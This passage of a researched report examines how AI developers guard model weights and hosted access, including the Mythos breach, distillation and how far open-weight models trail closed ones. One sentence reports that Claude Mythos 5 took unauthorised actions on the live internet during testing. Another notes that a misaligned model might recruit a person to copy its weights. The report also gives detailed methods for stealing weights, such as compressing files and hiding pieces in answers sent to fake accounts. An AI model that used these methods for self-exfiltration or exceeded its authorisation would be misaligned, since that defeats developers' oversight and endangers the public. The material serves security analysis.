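At SL2, researchers may still copy the weights to other servers, as long as the same protections apply to every copy. At SL3, the company keeps a small number of central copies, and several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each new one. RAND also suggests limits on how many people have each kind of access:

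- 20 people can copy the weights;
- 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network;
- 100 can run their own code on them through a connection that restricts how much data comes out.

The earlier formula for leaks by recipients also applies to employees. If each person with access has a 0.1% chance of taking the file, the chance that at least one does is about 2% if 20 people have access and 63% if 1,000 do. Limiting access also gives outside intruders fewer accounts worth hijacking.

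Software that lets staff run or fine-tune a model without reading its weights needs careful design. If it includes a function that returns even one weight at a time, a program could call that function billions of times and rebuild the whole file.

Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. It would also hinder safety research, because popular software for studying how models work internally needs full access to the weights.

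### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they do

Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Employees otherwise get only the access their role requires (least privilege). Company devices run only approved software. The report says 5.2% of the company's staff worked on security or closely related areas.

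Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It left out both state programmes that target the company specifically and about ten other groups with state-level resources.

ASL-3's protection against insiders is also limited to "basic" ones, whom Anthropic defines as people without access to the systems that process the weights. It excludes employees who have that access or can request it, and insiders working for a state. The two-person rule still applies to these employees, but Anthropic did not commit to stopping them. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders in general, so ASL-3 is a weaker commitment than its similar name might suggest.

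*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company falls short even of its own standard. The standard covers corporate spies, which the article takes to include espionage teams at the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon. A cloud provider owns the machines, so it is well placed to copy what runs on them. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to take equivalent precautions, such as audit logs and approval by several people, but this requirement offers little protection against a partner that decides to cheat.

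Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy in February 2026 and acknowledged that the protection needed for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. It gave RAND's finding on SL5 as an example. The company separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry.

Anthropic's plans include "moonshot" research into much stronger security, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that two projects had begun by April. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It calls these plans public goals rather than hard commitments.

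Google DeepMind has described a similar approach in less detail. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting how many people can access weights on their own. Staff would do their normal work through software that the company can make harder to attack. The extended abstract gives the aim as stopping "bad actors", without specifying which insiders or states the measures are expected to stop. The paper also treats the AI itself as an untrusted insider, since a model with goals its developer didn't intend might recruit someone to help it copy its weights.

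### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic has begun to limit how much data can leave the systems that hold its weights, though in 2025 it called these limits preliminary. Because the weights file is so large, copying it out under such limits takes longer, and the company may have time to notice an intruder before the whole file has left.

Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes (2,000 GB) and an intruder can send out 20 GB a day. The theft takes 2,000 / 20 = 100 days. If the company has a 1% chance of noticing on any given day, the chance that the intruder finishes undetected is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Compressing the file first changes the result:

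| Compression | Size of file | Time to send it | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 GB | 100 days | 37% |
| 16 times | 125 GB | About 6 days | 94% |
| 100 times | 20 GB | 1 day | 99% |

A company can set much lower limits for its own researchers. In one of RAND's examples, a server returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or 3.5 GB a year. Even the 20 GB file would take almost six years to copy out at that rate.

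A public service cannot work under such a limit because it has to send answers to its customers. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. If 100 million people use the service, the text alone comes to 3 terabytes a day, more than the 2-terabyte model.

At SL4, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves each protected installation in a year to about 5% of the size of the weights. For this model the limit would be 100 GB a year, enough for only about 9,000 such users, though compressing the answers would raise that number somewhat. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were an extremely useful defence that need not disrupt the service, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

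### How far a thief could compress a model

Quantisation normally has to produce a model that runs well straight away. A thief can accept more damage to the model, because they only need a file small enough to smuggle out and can repair the model later with further training.

To test this, Brown and colleagues divided the weights of two Qwen2 models into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a limited list of patterns. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way. After restoring the weights, they retrained the smaller model on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount originally used to train it. The table shows the restored models' scores on a general knowledge test where guessing scores 25%.

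| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% |

Brown and colleagues describe the 1.15-bit version as compressed 16 times, although 16 / 1.15 is closer to 14. The larger model lost far more of its ability, perhaps because they retrained it on only 50 million tokens. Random weights given the same retraining still scored close to guessing, so the knowledge had come from the compressed files.

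The evidence that weights can be compressed 100 times or more is much weaker. Brown and colleagues compressed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 160 times and found that the restored weights were close to the originals, but they did not fully test whether the model still worked.

They also estimated how compression would help someone who had already broken into the servers of a popular AI service. The thief hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers and collects them through fake accounts. If *M* is the size of the compressed file, *E* the data each account receives per day, *N* the number of accounts and *s* the share of that data the thief can use, the theft takes:

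days = *M* / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

With a model of 1.8 trillion parameters (3.6 terabytes), 200,000 accounts and a usable share of 10%, the formula gives these times:

| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |

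If the daily chance of detection were 0.1%, a thief limited to text would have about a 0.25% chance of getting the uncompressed file out, but an 83% chance with the compressed one.

These assumptions favour the thief. Brown and colleagues treat 200,000 fake accounts as an upper limit, and they assume that busier thieves are no more likely to be caught. The results also suggest a fairly simple precaution, which is to generate images and speech on separate servers so that only text has to leave the machines that hold the language model's weights. None of this helps against an employee who can plug in a USB drive, a case the researchers excluded.

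Brown and colleagues tested three defences. One, training a model to resist compression, made it only 3–10% harder to compress. Another regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers undid this for one layer of a model, but found a whole model much harder to restore.

They preferred the third defence, a watermark that records where and when a copy was in use. If a copy were stolen, the watermark could show the company which data centre it came from. The mark took a tenth of a second to compute and survived fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens. However, a watermark cannot prevent theft, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. Extreme compression would probably disturb the mark far more than a short round of fine-tuning.

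### Hardware that never exposes the weights

The compression attack depends on the thief being able to read unencrypted weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of a chip. In the version RAND recommends, the decryption key never leaves that area, and the only program that can run there is an audited one that outputs only the model's answers. This would prevent even the server's administrator from reading the weights.

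RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this approach. But in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for large AI services, and the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks.

RAND also called for a device that would hold the weights and run the model but offer no way to read the weights out. Companies already protect encryption keys this way, using devices called hardware security modules. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible improvements by importance. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by other states came first, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

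Secure hardware can fail too. RAND describes how attackers can freeze memory chips with liquid nitrogen to recover encryption keys, or fire a laser at a chip to make it malfunction. A device with very few functions would also hinder researchers who need to inspect or change a model. It would not prevent distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

### Confirmed thefts and unclear breaches

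The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks that RAND counted don't contradict this, because both models apparently got out through someone with legitimate access to a copy. NovelAI's loss of its image model in 2022 comes closest to an exception.

The breaches reported in 2026 don't clearly change this record. It is still unclear whether the intruders at Fireworks AI took usable weights. Contractors who obtained an API key for Anthropic's Mythos Preview could use the model but did not get a copy, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In 2023, a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the loss as private information about the company's technology, not weights.

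The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The LLaMA leak became known because someone posted the files on 4chan, but a state that stole a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

### Duties to protect weights and report their loss

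Anthropic notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call on leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. None of them prescribes a particular set of defences, such as RAND's SL3.

Under SB 53, large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, whether by insiders or outsiders. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so this rule may not require a company to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. The RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

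The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign it agree to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. They also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of weights, within five days.

In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) defined any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if it caused no harm. Such a rule would let officials learn of a theft before anyone misused the model, if the developer had noticed it.

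## Hosted access instead of copies, and the Mythos breach of 2026

A developer that keeps its weights private must still decide what outsiders may do with the model. *Structured Access* (2022), by the Oxford researcher Toby Shevlane, argued that developers should let people use a model without giving them enough information to copy or alter it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer their strongest models in roughly this way. In April 2026 news broke that a small online group had gained access to Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview, which can be compared with the leaks of weights.

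### The case for structured access

A weights file is information that people can read and copy, and it is also a tool they can use on the right computer. Shevlane proposed letting people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the file.

Publishing only part of the information rarely works for a technology with both good and bad uses. Users either know too little to run the model or enough to run it for any purpose. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Microsoft worried about offensive replies, so it published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Anyone who could find a substitute for that code online could still run the model. A developer also can't take information back, and recipients can pass it on, as the LLaMA leak showed a year after Shevlane's paper.

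Under structured access, the developer can build some controls into the model and others into the procedure for using it. For example, to prevent a model from being used for medical diagnosis, the developer could remove medical text from the training data or turn away applicants who want to diagnose patients. OpenAI used procedural rules for GPT-3. It generally allowed people to extract keywords from a passage, banned spam, and judged tools for writing social media posts case by case. OpenAI could enforce these rules because it saw the requests, and it could change the rules later.

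Shevlane acknowledged that this concentrates power in the developer's hands. One remedy would be for governments or independent bodies to set the rules, including a minimum level of access for outside researchers. Shevlane also doubted that publishing weights spreads power. Everyone becomes free to use the model, but nobody gains a say in how others use it, just as making handcuffs widely available does not give everyone the power to arrest people. People who are already powerful may benefit most. These are good reasons to doubt that open weights solve the problem, but structured access is still only as accountable as the rules around it, and in 2026 developers still wrote most of those rules.

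### What auditors miss from outside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need to do more than send a model questions. With white-box access, an auditor can compute stronger attacks, study the model's internal activity and fine-tune it to reveal capabilities hidden by its refusals. The paper also argued that auditors should see material outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

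OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, described earlier, show that a black-box audit can miss what a model can do once retraining has removed its refusals. An auditor who could only send the released model questions about biological threats would have recorded its score of zero.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Auditors can easily repeat their queries, the same method works on any kind of model, and the answers show how the system behaves in practice. An auditor with only the weights could miss the effect of the host's filters and hidden instructions. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than deeper access.

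The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Black-box tests measure what customers can get from a service today, while white-box tests give a better idea of what someone could get from a stolen or leaked copy. White-box tests therefore matter most when a developer is deciding how well to guard the weights.

### Deeper access without a copy

A host can switch off some safeguards for a trusted tester. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 this way in 2026. This shows what the model can do without filters, but not what fine-tuning might add. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access during the testing, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

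Researchers can study a model's internals through a remote interface by sending code to the host, which runs it on the model and returns the results. This lets them record the model's internal activity, or change it temporarily and see how the answer changes. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service led from Northeastern University, offers this for open-weight models. Because anyone can download those models, the service shows that such an interface can be built and run, but not that it can keep weights secret.

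The earlier toy model, which computes the score 2.93x − 1.88y, shows why weights are hard to keep secret. If an interface returned the score for any input, a researcher could learn both weights by entering x = 1 and y = 0 to get 2.93, then x = 0 and y = 1 to get −1.88. Rebuilding a real model would be vastly harder, but an interface that returns more detail still reveals more about the weights. Shevlane suggested that researchers could upload an automated analysis and receive only its results, or that hosts could reserve detailed access for people they trust. Receiving only results would hamper exploratory work, in which researchers often choose the next step after looking at the raw data.

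A secure enclave, the protected part of a chip described earlier, can hide the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. Each side loads its own material, and only the agreed results come out. This suits fixed tests with confidential questions. The non-profit OpenMined ran a pilot with Anthropic and AISI, using a public model and public questions as stand-ins. No one has yet shown that the method works for a full audit of a leading model.

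Auditors working on-site can be allowed to do almost anything, including fine-tuning, because they use the developer's machines under supervision. This is slow, and few people can do it at once. Authors suing OpenAI agreed in 2024 to inspect its training data this way, on an offline computer at the company's office, but the agreement did not cover weights.

Some audits need documents more than access to a model. The evaluator METR used non-public material from Anthropic to review part of the company's February 2026 risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

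All these arrangements cost money that small laboratories may not have. Shevlane suggested a shared platform, a "GitHub for structured access", where experts would decide who could use which abilities of each model. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that access programmes could entrench inequality among researchers, and recommends common procedures for granting access. Without such procedures, a well-known university may get access much more easily than an unknown one.

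### How outsiders reached Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In testing, it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave hosted access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations. These groups were meant to use the model to secure their systems before attackers had a similar one.

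On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private Discord channel had been using the model since the day it was announced. The channel's members look for information about unreleased AI models. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) pointed out that the group apparently had Mythos before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

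One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. This helped them guess the model's web address, because Anthropic used a similar format for its other models' addresses.

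The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that it had access. There is weaker evidence about how it used the model. Bloomberg's anonymous source said the group had avoided cybersecurity work, and Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* mentions simple tasks, such as making websites, that were less likely to attract attention. According to Information Security Buzz, a member told Bloomberg they were "interested in playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them". People who had broken into a restricted model had good reason to describe their use of it as harmless. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

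Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

In August Anthropic published a fuller account of what was probably the same incident. After an outside tip in April, the company confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The Next Web reports that this route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. That matches the 14 days between the announcement and Bloomberg's story, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention the Discord group and describes the method somewhat differently than Bloomberg does.

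No weights are reported to have left Anthropic's control, and the company said nobody took any. The public does not know which vendor was involved, how many people used the model, everything they asked it to do, or whether the claim about other unreleased models was true. It is also unclear why Anthropic learned of the access from a tip rather than from its own monitoring.

### The breach compared with a leak of weights

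| | Mythos breach | Leak of weights, such as LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer end access? | Yes. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning of it | No |
| Does the developer have a record of use? | Yes. Anthropic reviewed its logs | No |
| Do safeguards still apply? | Partly. The filters that block dangerous biology answers were not running | Only refusals trained into the weights, which the holder can remove |
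| Can the developer identify the user? | Partly. An account or key can lead to a contractor, but not necessarily to everyone who shared it | No. A recipient fingerprint may reveal whose copy leaked, but not who downloaded it |

Ending access helps only once the developer notices a problem. If both accounts describe the same incident, the group had Mythos for about two weeks, and Anthropic shut it out within an hour and a half of the tip. More than 99% of that time had passed before Anthropic knew. Ending access also can't erase what a user has saved, so if the group had asked Mythos for working attacks on a browser, it would still have them.

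Monitoring can also fail. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use disabled biological filters on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers and stopped flagged conversations from reaching reviewers. About 50,000 people produced 133 million exchanges there. Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it later used another model to screen them all. That model marked 1,197 as high risk, and staff read the 62 that had not come from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. A developer cannot do this kind of review after its weights leak, because it has no transcripts of how people use the copies.

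Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Someone planning a cyberattack can split it into requests that look harmless individually, so the host has to compare requests over time to detect it. The same records can reveal that an API key has been stolen, but they also contain customers' confidential work. Kovacs's *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic introduced a system for businesses that combines automated monitoring with zero data retention.

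Hosted access, like copies of the weights, is more likely to leak when more people have it. The earlier formula for leaks also applies to shared logins, although the host can cancel a login. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, said in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, so a breach "was bound to happen". Lindner also assumed that China already had access to Mythos, but his only evidence was how easily the Discord group got in.

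### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic launched two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government, citing national security, ordered it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). The company disabled both models for every customer the same day.

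No developer could cut off access to leaked weights this way. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut out Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* explains. A host usually knows which account sent a request, but not the nationality of the person using it.

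Some early testers kept access to the older Mythos Preview, which had been available to about 200 organisations by then. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the US companies Dragos and Cisco still had access, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had lost it. Anthropic could probably be more selective here because it knew each organisation on the list. But a US company may employ foreign nationals, so a list of approved organisations does not show which people are using the model.

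Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide. Customers abroad had lost a tool for 18 days through no fault of their own. Someone running a downloaded model would have kept access. Hosted access therefore lets the developer, and any government that can give the developer orders, cut off users.

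### Depending on the developer's goodwill

Outside testers can lose access too. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved Glasswing partners, with relaxed safeguards. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the company did not let the UK's AISI test the model before release, although similar US organisations could. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

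This could weaken the testing itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August risk report, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that AISI seemed much better at finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards than the company's other sources.

Even with copies of earlier models, AISI would have needed Anthropic's consent to test Mythos 5.1 before release. A copy does let a researcher repeat an experiment after the developer changes or withdraws the hosted version. To guarantee access to new models, governments would need something like the minimum access rules Shevlane proposed.

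### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, introduced earlier as training one model on another's answers, gets around the host's control of the weights. The copier sends many prompts to the hosted model, saves the answers and fine-tunes its own model to make those answers more likely. For a prompt *x* and a saved answer *t*, it minimises:

*L*(*w*) = −log *p*(*t* | *x*, *w*)

This is the same loss as in the adversarial attacks described earlier, except that the copier adjusts its own model's weights, *w*, instead of the prompt.

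Hosts can limit how many answers each account gets, but someone copying a model can open more accounts. With a limit of 200 answers a day per account, collecting a million answers would take one account nearly 14 years and 1,000 accounts five days. To stop this, the host has to recognise that apparently unrelated customers are working together.

The US agencies issued their warning about six Chinese companies in September 2026. Anthropic made similar accusations in a threat report that month, naming the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest as well as a safety concern, because it sells access to the models it says they copied.

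A model trained on another model's answers may pick up dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. One defence is to show users less of the original model's reasoning, which gives copiers less to train on. thezvi points out that this also makes it harder for honest users to see what the model is doing. Cutting off a copier's accounts stops them from collecting more answers, but it doesn't remove the answers already saved or the model trained on them.

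Distillation was also thezvi's main worry about the contractors who reached Mythos Preview. There is no public evidence that they attempted it, and a few people trying to avoid notice would have struggled to collect answers on the scale the agencies described.

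## The misuse that followed and how much the leaks added

People have misused AI models of every kind, but few documented cases trace back to leaked weights. The table shows how strongly public evidence links each of the best-known cases to a leak.

| Case | What people did | Source of the weights | Tie to a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, 2022 | Made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities | Stable Diffusion, days before its open release | Strong |
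| Tinder, 2023 | Generated dating profiles and automated chats | LLaMA, reportedly the leaked copy | Fairly strong |
| Alpaca, 2023 | Put a chatbot online that gave false and troubling answers | LLaMA, which its Stanford developers could apply for | Weak |
| ChatBIT, 2024 | Built a chatbot for military use | A Llama model of uncertain version | Weak |
| WormGPT, 2023 | Sold a chatbot for writing scam emails | GPT-J, an open-weight model | None |
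| Image tools on Hugging Face, 2025–26 | Shared tools for making sexual images of real people | Usually unstated | Not shown |

### From celebrity deepfakes to a military chatbot

The 4chan case is the strongest example of a leak adding to misuse, because users there reportedly began making the pictures before the public could download Stable Diffusion. The pictures harmed the people shown in them, but the official release a few days later would have allowed the same harm.

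In a June 2023 letter to Meta, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law mentioned only two things that people had actually done with LLaMA. One was its use on Tinder, for which the senators cited a Vice article about "Facebook's leaked AI". This deceived the people on the other end of the chats, but it was far milder than the fraud and malware the senators feared. The other was Alpaca, a research demonstration that Stanford took offline soon after release. It had faults, but it would have had the same ones without the leak.

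The senators also warned about deepfakes, which they said feature women 96% of the time. In the article they cited, 96% is the share of deepfake videos that were pornographic. The article dates from 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion, so deepfake pornography was already common before any of these models leaked.

ChatBIT is the most alarming case and one of the least certain. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutes linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built it on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters and tuned it to answer military questions. Both the leaked LLaMA and the openly released Llama 2 came in that size. When the researchers published their paper in June 2024, anyone had been able to download Llama 2 for almost a year, so they did not need a leaked copy, and Reuters did not show that they had used one.

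Most criminal chatbots whose origin is known were built on published or hosted models. In July 2023, the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT as a version of GPT-J, which EleutherAI had published in 2021. In 2025, another firm, Cato Networks, found newer chatbots under the WormGPT name that ran on Mistral's Mixtral, an open-weight model, and xAI's Grok, a hosted model whose restrictions the sellers had bypassed with prompts.

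*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored models, shows that these models can be hard to recognise because some are not labelled as uncensored. The researchers mapped how models and training datasets on Hugging Face descend from one another, then used a few known examples to predict which other models were uncensored. One of their examples, Nous-Capybara-7B, came from Mistral's open-weight 7-billion-parameter model and three datasets whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals.

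### Why the trail goes cold

Openly released successors soon gave criminals a simpler source than a leak. Llama 2 came out four and a half months after the LLaMA torrent. As Björkegren recounts, many variants of Llama then appeared, and Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and eventually Google and OpenAI released open-weight models too. Meta counted nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models in 2024. A scam chatbot built on some version of Llama therefore probably came from an official copy.

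Investigators could settle the question by comparing the chatbot's weights with the leaked files, but they often see only its answers. The developer can't help, because it has no record of how people use downloaded copies.

The short list of cases is therefore weak evidence that little misuse occurred. If a fraudster had used LLaMA to write convincing emails in April 2023, the emails would have looked like any others to the victims. The missing records also don't support the conclusion that a large amount of misuse went unseen.

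### The case that the leaks added little

Marginal risk is the harm that a leak or release adds beyond what other available tools allow. Suppose scammers trick 1,000 people a month with existing tools, then switch to a leaked model and trick 1,020. The leak has added only 20 victims a month, even though the scammers now use the leaked model on all 1,020. Attributing all of them to the leak would make its effect look 51 times as large as it is.

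Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Under this test, anyone who says that an open model is dangerous should first specify the threat, then establish how large the risk is without the model and how well existing defences cope. With that baseline, they can show how much risk the model adds and how hard the added risk would be to defend against. They should also state their assumptions.

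LLaMA does well on this test. ChatGPT and most of Meta's OPT models were already available, and the senators' letter cites the misuse of ChatGPT for phishing, malware and financial fraud. A spam filter that judges a message by its sender and links works equally well whoever wrote the text. Kapoor and colleagues argued that the hard part of propaganda is getting people to see it, which a language model does little to change. On this argument, LLaMA mostly lowered the already low cost of generating text for spam and propaganda.

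In their two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws automatically but considerable for sexual deepfakes, which open image models had made much easier to create and which were poorly defended against. The judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024, when models were far worse at hacking than they are now.

The test also depends on what people compare the model with. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that interpreting marginal risk requires a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. The LLaMA leak added little compared with OPT, but more compared with ChatGPT, whose host could ban scammers. And if each new model passes by being only slightly riskier than the last, the baseline keeps rising, as OpenAI's staff acknowledged when they tested gpt-oss.

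### How far open-weight models lag behind

The marginal-risk argument is weakest when a leaked model is much more capable than any model people can already download. Researchers can roughly measure how far ahead a leading closed model is by testing an open-weight model, finding the closed model that had already reached the same score, and counting the months between their release dates.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute measured how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking skills. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which put it four months behind.

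The second kind of test simulated an attack on a company network. One such attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than separate tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so the results don't show how either model would fare against a well-guarded company.

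The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index is imprecise for single models. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and the closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But the likely range for each score spans more than ten points and the two ranges mostly overlap, so Kimi K2.6 could be the more capable model.

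Epoch later built a similar index for hacking. Lee and Barry (2026) applied it to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists these estimates alongside one from 2025. The most recent figure is from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. The model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

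| Published | What the tests covered | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| July 2026 | Hacking: separate tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| July 2026 | Hacking: whole attacks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking: combined index | 6–7 months | Lee and Barry |
| December 2026 | Hacking: whole attacks | 4 months to launch, 5 to published weights | AISI |

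AISI had measured a lag in hacking skills of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag shortened and has since stayed roughly the same.

How far open models appear to lag depends on the test as well as the model. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. The gap on the hardest tasks can also be much larger than the average lag suggests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking when British and American institutes tested it, but still fell well short of the leading US models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser.

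AISI's tests may also overstate how far the open-weight models lag, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them, as an attacker might. The open-weight models also cost less to run. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

### What a leak of Mythos would have added

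These lags give a rough way to estimate what a leak adds. Let *L* be the time in months before an open-weight model matches the leaked one, *t* the leaked model's age when it gets out, and *h* the extra harm it allows per month beyond what people can do with open-weight models. While *t* is less than *L*:

added harm = *h* × (*L* − *t*)

With a lag of five months, a model that leaks after one month gives attackers a four-month advantage, while one that leaks after six months gives them none. The formula treats *h* as constant, which it rarely is. Some of the damage from those four months, such as the theft of medical records, would also last long after an equally good open model appeared.

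For LLaMA, both *h* and the remaining time were probably small. Falcon came out about three months after the torrent, and nobody has shown that LLaMA let criminals do anything important that they couldn't already do.

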